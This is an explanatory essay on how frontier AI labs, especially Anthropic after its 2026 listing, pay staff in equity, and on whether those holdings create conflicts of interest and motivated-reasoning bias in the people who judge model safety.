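# Equity, Pay and the Safety Judgment of AI Researchers

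## How frontier AI labs pay their staff

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The labs pay their researchers partly in cash and partly in equity, which is an ownership stake or some other claim on the company's value. They rely on some of these researchers, here called risk evaluators, to judge whether a new model is safe enough to train, use or release. An evaluator may therefore own equity whose value depends partly on her conclusions.

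Equity may bias AI researchers' estimates of risk, and it may also raise the financial cost of acting on those estimates, for instance by resigning. How strong either effect could be depends on the structure and size of the pay. The sums grew sharply on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq.

### Options, restricted stock and vesting

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at an exercise price, which the company sets on the day of the grant. If the share price rises above the exercise price, the employee can buy at the exercise price and keep the difference. If it falls below, the employee gains nothing by exercising the option and can let it lapse. Anthropic granted options in 2024 at an average exercise price of $1.30, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). The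 article drew on the company's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. At the offer price of $83, an option with that exercise price carries a gain of $81.70 before tax.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share. Unlike an option, it has no exercise price, so it keeps some value even after a steep fall in the share price. Growing companies often move from options to RSUs once their shares have become expensive. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), Anthropic's RSUs require the employee to stay for a period, four years for most awards, and the company to go public. Until November 2026, an Anthropic employee's RSUs would turn into shares only if the listing went ahead.

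Vesting is the schedule by which a grant becomes the employee's own. Many schedules start with a cliff, an initial period of service in which nothing vests. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has a typical schedule but an unusually large grant. He received 14 million options at $1.30 in 2024. A quarter of them vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If he had left before the first year was up, he would normally have kept none of them. About 292,000 options vest each month after that, for a gain of nearly $24 million a month at the offer price.

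Few employees have grants of that size, but for all of them, a higher share price makes each further month of service worth more. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, said Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. That is one outsider's impression, and people also stay because they like the work.

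### Turning equity into cash

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on an exchange, so they rely mainly on tender offers, which are sales that the company arranges at a set price and usually caps. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years of service sell up to 20 percent of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a much larger offer in April 2026, shareholders, including employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Selling early lowers a person's exposure to the company, but those who sold in April 2026 received less than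 a third of the price that public investors paid seven months later.

After a company lists, a lock-up typically bars insiders from selling for three to six months so that their shares do not flood the market. Anthropic's lock-up is staggered. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell up to another 35 percent after the company reports its results for fiscal 2026. Together with directors, officers, consultants and former employees, they could sell as many as 316 million shares on the first day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The seven co-founders must hold most of their stock for up to a year, but they may transfer up to 29 percent of it from about halfway through that period.

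Once those two windows have closed, most staff will have to sell through a 10b5-1 plan, in which they commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. US rules require at least 30 days between the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Companies usually keep such plans for senior executives. Applying them to a whole workforce lets managers talk more openly inside the company about matters that could move the share price, with less fear of insider trading. It also prevents an employee who learns something alarming about a model from selling shares the next day.

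### The scale of holdings at Anthropic

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to a company statement reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. On 30 September, holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, with an average exercise price of $2.91. About $73 billion of those gains came from vested options, which holders could exercise immediately. The other $46 billion came from options that would vest only if their holders kept working for the company.

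Press coverage of the listing focused on another figure, an average of about $44 million per employee. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) gives the calculation. There were 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under RSUs. Multiplying the total by $83 a share gives $232.5 billion, and dividing that by 5,300 employees gives $43.9 million.

The calculation ignores the exercise price, but subtracting it would lower the average by only about $1 million per employee. More importantly, about $16 million of the average comes from RSUs, and on listing day employees had yet to complete the service those units require. The figure excludes the founders' own stakes, worth $19 billion to $20 billion each at the offer price according to Mint (2026), and any shares that staff already own outright from options they exercised earlier. At the first day's opening price of $111.50,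 the average was $59.1 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026). By the close, at $97.17, it had fallen to about $51 million.

The average mainly obscures the gap between employees who joined early and those who joined late. Someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average hold about $66 million of stock once it vests, according to a New York Times analysis that Weinberg describes in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Timing mattered more than rank, and staff well outside research also gained. When Anthropic advertised in May 2024 for an administrative assistant to manage calendars and expense claims, it offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and called equity "a major component of the total compensation".

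Anthropic did not disclose individual employees' holdings in the filing, so nobody outside the company knows how the total is divided among them. Two firms have tried to model it. CNN reported Hill's estimates, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* includes both Hill's estimates and those of Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

| | Hill | Sacra |
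|---|---|---|
| People counted | Current employees | Current and former employees |
| Equity counted | Holdings at the time of the listing | Vested equity only, before tax |
| Company valuation | Not given in the reports | $1.35 trillion |
| $1 million or more | About 5,100 (96 percent of staff) | Roughly 2,800 |
| $10 million or more | About 2,800 | No estimate reported |
| $100 million or more | About 600 | No estimate reported |

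The figure of 2,800 appears in both columns by coincidence and refers to different things. At $1 million, where the two estimates can be compared, Hill's count is nearly double Sacra's, even though Sacra includes former employees. Vesting probably explains much of the gap. More than four-fifths of the workforce joined after the end of 2024, and many of the newest hires hold grants that have barely begun to vest. Hill seems to count those grants, while Sacra leaves them out. Reuters could not verify either estimate. Investors told CNBC that at least 400 employees have $100 million or more, which is lower than Hill's figure.

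Hill's measure is more useful for studying biased judgment, if its underlying model is sound, because unvested shares lose value along with vested ones when the price drops. Sacra's measure is closer to what a person could expect to keep after resigning. By Hill's numbers, more than half the staff hold over $10 million each, and the top 600 or so together hold at least a quarter of the $232 billion.

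### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has no public share price, and its staff still depend on tender offers to turn equity into cash. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said the company put the listing off to address safety concerns.

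OpenAI's commercial arm sat under a non-profit, and for years employees received profit participation units, an unusual form of equity that gave them a claim on a share of the company's future profits instead of stock. Staff could sell the units in tender offers, much as they would have sold stock. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized the commercial arm as a public benefit corporation with conventional stock. Exit agreements once put even vested units at risk, which added to the cost of leaving.

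The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That figure values one year's awards when they were granted, so it is not comparable to Anthropic's $44 million, which is the value of accumulated holdings after a steep rise in share price. Anthropic's yearly stock expense looks much smaller than its employees' wealth for the same reason. The company recorded $2.2 billion of stock compensation for the first half of 2026, which excluded RSUs because accounting rules did not allow it to record them until a listing was probable.

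OpenAI also made its equity easier to earn. In 2025 it cut the vesting cliff for new hires from twelve months to six, and in December it told staff that it would abolish the cliff. A researcher who has second thoughts in her first months therefore has less to lose by leaving. Retention packages have the opposite effect because they are conditional on staying. In August 2025 OpenAI promised roughly a thousand researchers and engineers special bonuses, payable in instalments over two years. The Verge reported that the most sought-after researchers would receive several million dollars each.

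Those bonuses came during a hiring contest with Meta. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people had seen offers that large and that the sums were not simply cash on signing. Both men had a stake in how the offers were perceived, and neither published a contract.

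Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, earn most of their money from advertising, so a late AI model is likely to move their share prices less than it would move the price of a company like Anthropic that sells little else. An evaluator at Meta with $10 million in stock therefore probably has less money at stake in a safety decision about any one release than an evaluator at Anthropic with the same amount.

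### The match for donated shares

Anthropic encourages its staff to give equity to charity by matching their pledges. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The co-founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

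Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to honor charitable pledges that staff made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. Both figures depend on the share price on the day of transfer and on whether employees carry out their pledges. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

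The match weakens the tie between an evaluator and the share price less than its size suggests. It covers only vested shares, and the employee keeps at least half of those. The pledged part still depends on the company's success for as long as it remains in Anthropic stock. If an early employee with $10 million in vested shares pledges half, her own stake falls to $5 million, but the causes she has chosen stand to receive $20 million with the company's contribution. The total that she cares about and that moves with the share price then grows from $10 million to $25 million. If she gives because she wants the money to do good, that growth may affect her more than the drop in her own stake.

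### Who decides on a release, and what a decision can cost

Before a lab releases a model, evaluators and red-teamers (staff who attack the model to find its weaknesses) test it. Safety leads then make a recommendation based on the results, and executives decide. Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force up to 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the latter post in 2024. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

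The employees among these people normally receive the same stock as other staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, each received options and 1.7 million restricted stock units in 2025, in addition to their founders' shares. Some critics have proposed paying evaluators in cash instead.

Anthropic has one body outside this arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect directors to the company's board. Anthropic says these trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time. That could matter because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says of ordinary corporate boards, paying directors in stock helps align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders. But the trustees choose directors and do not rule on individual models. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the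 founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trustees. The employees' votes on such matters come from a special class of share, which the company allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

A hypothetical evaluator holds $10 million in her employer's stock. She concludes that a new model needs three more months of work before release, her managers agree, and the share price falls 5 percent on the news. Her holding loses $500,000 in value. For comparison, Dario Amodei's salary has been $700,000 a year since June 2025. An employee with Anthropic's average holding of $44 million would lose $2.2 million from the same fall in share price, and a co-founder would lose nearly $1 billion.

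How much an employee loses when the share price falls depends on the type of equity. Shares and RSUs lose value in proportion to the price. The gain on an option falls by a larger percentage, multiplied by a factor of S/(S − K), where S is the share price and K the exercise price. With the share at $83 and an exercise price of $1.30, the factor is close to one, and a 5 percent drop costs the holder about 5 percent. With an exercise price of $70, the gain per option is only $13, and the same drop of $4.15 removes almost a third of it. A delay that lowers the share price can therefore cost a recent hire with options a larger fraction of her holdings than it costs a colleague who joined years earlier.

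A 5 percent move is not large for a stock like this. Anthropic's fell by as much as 10 percent in premarket trading on its second day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Labs do delay models, as OpenAI did in September 2026 after a new model did poorly in safety evaluations. It is less certain that a delay lowers the share price at all. Investors might see it as a sign of care or as protection against a costly accident, and a price that dips on the news can recover when the model ships. On listing day, Dario Amodei promised investors that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, so the share price may already reflect some expected delay.

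The $500,000 also overstates the expected cost to the evaluator of calling for the delay, because several people contribute to the decision. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her view will decide the outcome, the expected cost is $100,000. She bears that cost while staying in her job, and it comes on top of anything she would forfeit by leaving. She also cannot avoid it by selling first. Trading on knowledge of an unannounced delay would normally be illegal, and under a 60-day plan the sale would probably come too late.

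## When a financial stake is a conflict of interest

Broadly, a person has a conflict of interest when someone relies on her judgment and she has another interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable. An evaluator who could lose $500,000 by calling for a delay has a financial stake in her answer. Whether that stake is a conflict of interest depends on who relies on the answer and what she owes them.

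The term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. In *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, Davis and Johnston (2009) date the first court case to use it in roughly its modern sense to 1949, and they could find no ordinary English dictionary with an entry before 1971. Lawyers had worried about the same problem for much longer under names such as "adverse interest". Current definitions agree on most easy cases but disagree on some that matter at a frontier lab.

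### The main definitions

Michael Davis, a philosopher who works on engineering ethics, holds that a person has a conflict of interest when she is in a relationship that requires her to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and has an interest that tends to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgment. Davis uses "judgment" to mean the part of the work that a clerk with a rulebook could not do as well. An engineer can fail in competence because she does not know what her profession expects her to know. Davis explains in *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* that a fully competent engineer can still fail in independence, because some pressure or loyalty makes her less likely to do the job as a competent colleague would.

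Davis took the idea from legal ethics. In Davis (2025), *Learning to Teach Engineering Ethics*, he recalls noticing that an earlier analysis by the philosopher Joseph Margolis overlooked how lawyers treated the problem. The American Bar Association's code of 1970 already treated it as a threat to a lawyer's "independent judgment", which arises within one role, without a clash between two. On that view, an evaluator's shares matter if they make her a less reliable evaluator, whether or not she feels torn between being an evaluator and being a shareholder.

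In a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever a person's professional duties put first, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. Secondary interests include money, prestige and the wish to help friends. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about the primary one. Thompson did not think secondary interests were bad in themselves. A doctor may properly want to earn a living, and a problem arises only if she gives money too much weight in a professional decision.

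Thompson later sat on a committee at the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, that adapted his definition in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions. The committee said a conflict's severity depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do, and it listed three questions about each. It did not offer a formula, because it thought that what counts as undue depends on the context.

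### Where the definitions disagree

The word "undue" is one source of disagreement. Rodwin argues in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018) that it is hard to tell when an influence has become undue, so the wording tends to narrow what institutions regulate. He prefers the traditional legal usage, in which a person has a conflict of interest if she has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role and also has incentives or loyalties that encourage her to breach that obligation. The 2009 committee had already partly addressed Rodwin's objection by stating that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone.

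Rodwin also complains that Thompson wrote only about judgment, while the law protects loyalty as well. Suppose an executive knows that a model is dangerous but releases it to support the share price. His estimate of the risk is sound, but he has betrayed the people who trusted him to act on it. The legal definition clearly covers this case, and so does the committee's, because it added "or actions" to Thompson's wording. Davis's definition covers it only if the decision to release counts as a further exercise of judgment, which seems reasonable but stretches the idea of unreliability.

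The writers differ most over which interests count. The committee included professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests, but thought policies could reasonably focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate. Some medical writers also count intellectual commitments, such as a psychiatrist's hostility to medication. Rodwin objects that every source of bias would then be a conflict of interest and the term would stop being useful. By contrast, Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, defends a definition that covers threats to good judgment in the broadest terms.

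A researcher who has argued for ten years that advanced AI could kill everyone has a reputation at stake when she evaluates a model, and so does a colleague who has spent ten years mocking the idea. Both have a conflict of interest under a broad definition like Schwab's, but under Rodwin's narrower one they do only if money or a divided loyalty is also involved. Rodwin's definition is more practical for questions about pay, because a lab can pay an evaluator in cash instead of stock but cannot hire one who has no views about AI.

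### Bias, corruption and divergent goals

A conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation, while bias is a distortion in her judgment, so she can have a conflict without being biased. A conflict can also lead her to err against her own interest. Davis discusses a professor who serves on a committee that awards research grants while applying for one himself. He may favor his own proposal, or he may try so hard to be fair that he goes too easy on his rivals, and he cannot know which he is doing. An evaluator anxious to prove that her stock does not influence her might likewise exaggerate a model's risks.

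A corrupt evaluator knowingly misreports her beliefs for gain, but a biased evaluator believes what she reports, as participants did in the experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010).

Neither problem is present when an evaluator judges a risk accurately and the company uses that judgment to serve shareholders at other people's expense. An example shows how the three cases differ. A model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $10 billion and other people $90 billion. A three-month delay would remove the risk and cost the company $500 million. The expected harm is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so society as a whole gains from the delay. But the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so shareholders do better if it releases the model now.

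If bias leads the evaluator to put the chance at 0.3 percent, the expected harm appears to be $300 million, and releasing the model looks right even to a manager who counts everybody's losses. A corrupt evaluator believes the 1 percent figure but reports 0.3 percent. If the only problem is divergent goals, the evaluator reports 1 percent and the executives release the model anyway. An independent estimate of the probability could expose the bias or the lie, but it would not change the minds of executives who already accept the 1 percent figure. Equity can contribute to all of these failures. It gives an evaluator a reason to hope for a low number, and it gives everyone who holds it a reason to care more about the company's $500 million than about strangers' losses.

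### Why a conflict need not involve wrongdoing

*Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, a guidance chapter from the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that deals with research misconduct, treats a conflict as a feature of a person's situation rather than their conduct. Lawyers take the same view. They run into conflicts all the time, as Davis and Johnston observe, and the profession censures only those who take on a client without properly addressing the conflict. An AI researcher does nothing wrong by accepting the standard pay package, which her employer designed and most of her colleagues also have.

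People with conflicts often reply that money would never affect their decisions. The National Academies committee thought this reply missed the point, because a policy on conflicts is not a judgment of any one person's motives. Investigators usually cannot discover those motives, and a serious attempt would invade the person's privacy and take a lot of time. In a collection that Dudzinski reviews in *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, Martin and Gabard also avoid the need to know a person's motives. They ask how the interest would affect a typical person in the role, so an evaluator may have a conflict even if she is confident in her own integrity.

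A more careful reply is that outsiders should judge the decision and ignore the finances. The committee answered that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage has happened. AI model releases fit that description well. Few people outside a lab can check whether its tests were good enough, and a dangerous ability that the tests missed may appear only once many people are using the model.

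Some public bodies try to soften the term by dividing conflicts into kinds. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, written for Australian state officials, separates actual, potential and perceived conflicts. The 2009 committee rejected the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts. That contrast suggests that a conflict becomes real only when somebody gives in to it, and by then it may be better called misconduct.

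### The objection that employees serve the company

A lab hires people to advance its interests, and stock makes them want the company to succeed, so it is hard to see what the stock conflicts with. This objection is strong because it accepts Davis's definition. If an evaluator exercises judgment on the company's behalf, a stake in the company should make her more faithful to it. Davis also allows an engineer to continue despite a conflict that is not too serious if the employer gives informed consent, and the lab is well informed about this conflict because it granted the stock.

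Contrary to the objection, a company does not always benefit when its employees want it to do well, because it also needs to know the truth about its products. The University of British Columbia's *Ethics and Conflict of Interest* points out that employers value professionals largely for their objectivity. According to guidance from the LSU Law Center, a scientist or engineer owes her employer a competent interpretation of the technical facts, and an employer who lacks her expertise cannot release her from that duty just by saying he does not want to hear it.

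Equity can interfere with this duty, particularly when the employee can sell soon. She may gain from a release that lifts the share price this spring, even if it leads to an accident that hurts the company next year. An employee who must hold her shares for years has the opposite incentive, because an accident would hurt her too. So equity sometimes conflicts with the company's interest, but this alone does not show that it usually does.

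More importantly, others besides the company rely on the evaluator. Colleagues who cannot test a model themselves depend on those who can. OpenAI has an internal safety board whose task is to review new models before release, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), an account of testimony by the company's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Regulators and members of the public read labs' safety reports, and most have no other way to learn what the tests found. They did not grant the evaluator her stock, and an employer cannot consent to the conflict on their behalf. Davis himself includes the public, along with clients and employers, among those who need engineers to be reliable.

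The labs' promises also weaken the objection. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to help the world pass safely through the transition to very powerful AI. An evaluator who joins on those terms serves her employer by warning that a release would harm people, even if the warning lowers the share price. A skeptic would probably be right that a mission statement is vague and places no legal duty on an ordinary employee. But a lab that asks the public to trust its safety reports because of its mission cannot consistently hold that the staff who prepare them owe a duty only to shareholders.

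The objection holds in some cases. If a company makes no such promises, publishes no safety claims and uses an employee's judgment only for its own purposes, her stock may not conflict with any duty she has. The company might still harm the public, but the cause would be a difference between its goals and the public's, and changing how it pays her would not obviously fix that.

### Six people with a stake in a lab

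The committee wrote its six questions for medicine, but they apply fairly well to an evaluator who holds $10 million in her employer's stock and helps judge whether a model is ready for release.

| Question | Answer for the release evaluator |
|---|---|
| How valuable is the secondary interest? | Worth many times her annual salary |
| How long and close is the relationship? | Years of vesting with one employer |
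| How much discretion does she have? | She helps choose the tests and interprets unclear results |
| How important is the primary interest? | It is the safety of the people whom the model could affect |
| How wide are the possible consequences? | Potentially millions of users, and others who never use the model |
| How accountable is she? | Colleagues review her work, but most of them own the same stock |

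The last answer is the most troubling. Independent review makes a conflict less serious, but the committee insisted that the reviewers have no conflicts of their own. The evaluator's discretion matters almost as much. As the committee noted, the lead investigator of a clinical trial makes many small and often hidden decisions, such as whether to blame the treatment for a patient's illness. An evaluator makes similar decisions when she chooses which failures to count and how hard to push a model before concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability. Her conflict would be less serious if labs agreed on fixed tests, because standard methods leave less room for improper influence.

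The committee suggested comparing the size of a stake with the typical income of people in the same profession. This comparison works badly for AI researchers, because many of a researcher's colleagues may hold stakes as large as hers, and that does not reduce her own stake's influence on her.

A pretraining engineer works on the first and largest stage of a model's training. When she decides how to make the training run faster, the company relies on her judgment, and her stock gives her a reason to do it well. Her stock becomes a conflict of interest when she must decide whether to remove dangerous biological texts from the training data, or whether strange behavior during a run is worth reporting. Others then rely on her for safety, and a cautious decision may delay a product that makes her richer. She can move in and out of a conflict within a day, so a rule that applies only to people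 with "safety" in their job titles would not cover her.

An office administrator with $10 million in stock has as much money at stake as the evaluator, but she has no conflict of interest over a release because nobody relies on her judgment about it. That would still be true if she held $100 million. The committee similarly thought that most administrative staff at universities had little power to influence research.

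A chief executive has more discretion than anyone else at the lab, and usually a much larger stake. His case is complicated because he also has duties to shareholders. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. When the two conflict, the committee would call this a conflict of obligation, since both have a claim to priority. Lawyers often call such cases conflicts of interest too, as when one lawyer represents both sides in a dispute. The chief executive's own shares add a conflict of interest in the narrower sense, because he profits from favoring the shareholders.

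A former employee who comments in public may still own the lab's stock, and her audience relies on her because she was once an insider. How much the stock matters depends on what she says. Davis, discussing an engineer who had to support a past employer's application, found a conflict in giving a professional opinion but not in testifying that he had made certain calculations. A former researcher who reports that a test took place on a certain date is stating a fact that others can check. If she also says that the model is safe, she is exercising judgment, and her listeners should consider her shares when deciding how much weight to give it. Someone who has sold all her shares and joined a competitor also has a financial interest, which probably favors a harsher judgment of her former lab.

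The holder who has pledged her shares to charity is harder to classify, but she still has a conflict of interest. She will not spend the money on herself, and the committee thought that payments that add to a professional's own income may cause more concern than payments to an institution. The law often treats the financial interests of close family and business associates as a person's own, but a charity is usually a more distant connection. Even so, she wants the charity to have the money, and a company match like Anthropic's raises the amount at stake. On Davis's account, that desire can interfere with her judgment just as greed can. She cannot call this a conflict between two duties instead, because raising money for charity is not part of an evaluator's job.

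### Greg Brockman's testimony

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, testified on 4 May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk had co-founded and funded OpenAI as a non-profit and now ran a rival lab. He alleged that OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure betrayed its mission to benefit humanity and that its leaders had wrongfully profited from his donations. Brockman told the court that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and that he had put none of his own money into the company (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). A Forbes Italia profile put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September 2026 (Park, *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*, 2026).

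Musk's lawyers drew on a private diary that Brockman kept in 2017, when OpenAI was still entirely a non-profit. In one line he considered what would take him to $1 billion. In another he wrote that converting OpenAI to a for-profit without Musk's knowledge would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The Indian Express reported that Brockman said in court that he had meant it would be hard to look at himself in the mirror, but that the change would still serve OpenAI's mission.

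In 2017, Brockman was helping to decide whether a charity should take on a commercial form that could make him very rich. The charity and its donors relied on his judgment, so he had a conflict of interest on every definition above. The line about $1 billion shows that he was aware of the money, but not that it determined his view. OpenAI maintained that it could not have raised enough capital as a traditional non-profit, and the case is hard because Brockman could have sincerely believed this and been right. He would have had a conflict even if the decision was correct, and an outsider cannot tell from his diary what he would have concluded with nothing to gain.

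Brockman's shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, are easier to assess. He owned them at times when OpenAI was planning to spend a significant amount on the company's chips, and he had also argued that OpenAI should buy Cerebras or merge with it. An employee's stake in his employer might align their interests, but this stake was in a supplier, so a higher price for Cerebras would have benefited Brockman at OpenAI's expense. When asked whether he had a conflict of interest, he said he had disclosed the investment to colleagues, though not directly to Musk, who was "sometimes hard to get a hold of". By Davis's standard, telling colleagues was enough only if they had the authority to accept the risk on OpenAI's behalf.

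The court also heard that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in Altman's family office. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk in an email that this would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Rodwin would class this partly as a divided loyalty, because the gift could have influenced Brockman in any dispute between Altman and others at OpenAI, even if Brockman had no financial interest in the outcome.

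Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge then dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Brockman had a conflict of interest, or whether money had affected his judgment.

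## How a stake in the answer biases a judgment

Nobody can rerun 2017 without Brockman's financial stake, but experimenters can run a similar test on smaller decisions. They randomly assign people stakes that make them hope for different answers, show everyone the same evidence, and compare their answers. If the groups consistently differ, the stakes are almost certainly the cause.

Psychologists attribute such differences to motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favors the conclusion they want to be true, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which much later research builds on, distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer, called a directional goal. Someone with money at stake often has both. The wish to be accurate usually makes people think harder and use better methods. Kunda suspected,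 though nobody had seriously tested the idea at the time, that it could increase bias in people who also have a directional goal, because thinking harder helps them find more reasons for the answer they want.

### From a wish to a belief

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their wish affects how they build the case, but they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it.

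A stake in the answer first affects the search for evidence. Kunda suggested that a wish may only determine which question people ask themselves. Someone who has just bought a house asks whether it was a good purchase, and people tend to test an idea by looking for examples that fit it. In two studies, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group recalled more times they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. Presumably most people in both groups had memories of both kinds, so the difference probably came from which memories they searched for.

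People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. Kunda had earlier given participants an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious. In a later study with B. R. Sherman, readers threatened by a finding listed fewer strengths in the research behind it and rated its methods as less sound.

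Checking some evidence more closely than the rest can mislead a person even if all her criticisms are correct. Suppose five studies find a drug safe, five find it harmful, and two on each side have a serious flaw. A reader who checks all ten discards four and is left with three on each side. A reader who hopes the drug is safe checks only the five that found harm, discards two, and is left with five studies for safety and three against. If she starts at even odds and treats each remaining study as doubling the odds of its conclusion, she ends at 4 to 1, or 80 percent confidence that the drug is safe.

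Wanting a particular answer can also affect when a person stops looking for evidence. Kunda took this idea from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who called the point at which people stop producing and testing hypotheses "freezing". If each new piece of evidence is equally likely to point either way, someone who always examines five pieces finds a majority for the welcome answer half the time. Someone who examines up to five, but stops as soon as the welcome answer is ahead, finishes with it ahead about 69 percent of the time. Kunda thought that stopping was only part of the explanation. A motivated person may also search for longer than usual, asking whether the method was faulty, then whether the researcher was incompetent, then whether the results were weak.

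People with a stake in a conclusion must still find it reasonable. Klein and Kunda showed participants a man who got a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner, and they justified this by attributing more of his score to luck and assuming that the average student would also do well. But even his future opponents rated him above average, because they could not ignore the perfect score. This kind of bias shifts a judgment but rarely reverses it. It also requires information that people can interpret favorably. In a study by Omoto and Borgida, white men who expected to date a white woman did not rate her as any more likable than men who expected only a brief meeting. They knew little about her beyond her taste in food and colors, so they had almost no basis for a more flattering judgment.

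In some experiments, wanting an outcome may have changed how people interpreted its probability without changing their estimate of it. Two people can agree that an event has a 60 percent chance, but one may call it "slightly likely" and the other "somewhat likely". This bias could affect their decisions, but comparing their numerical estimates would not reveal it.

Kunda thought the evidence that wishes affect conclusions was strong, but most of the evidence for a selective search of memory was indirect, and she called that part of the case "by no means ironclad". She also took seriously an objection from the 1970s that people reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already expect. Expectation alone can distort a judgment. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture slides by an MIT economist, describes an experiment in which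 students played detectives investigating a theft. Some were told that 80 percent of suspects were guilty and others were told 20 percent, and this affected whom they judged guilty after the interrogation. To show that a stake causes bias, an experimenter therefore has to assign it at random, so that people who gain from an answer are no more likely than others to have expected it.

### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

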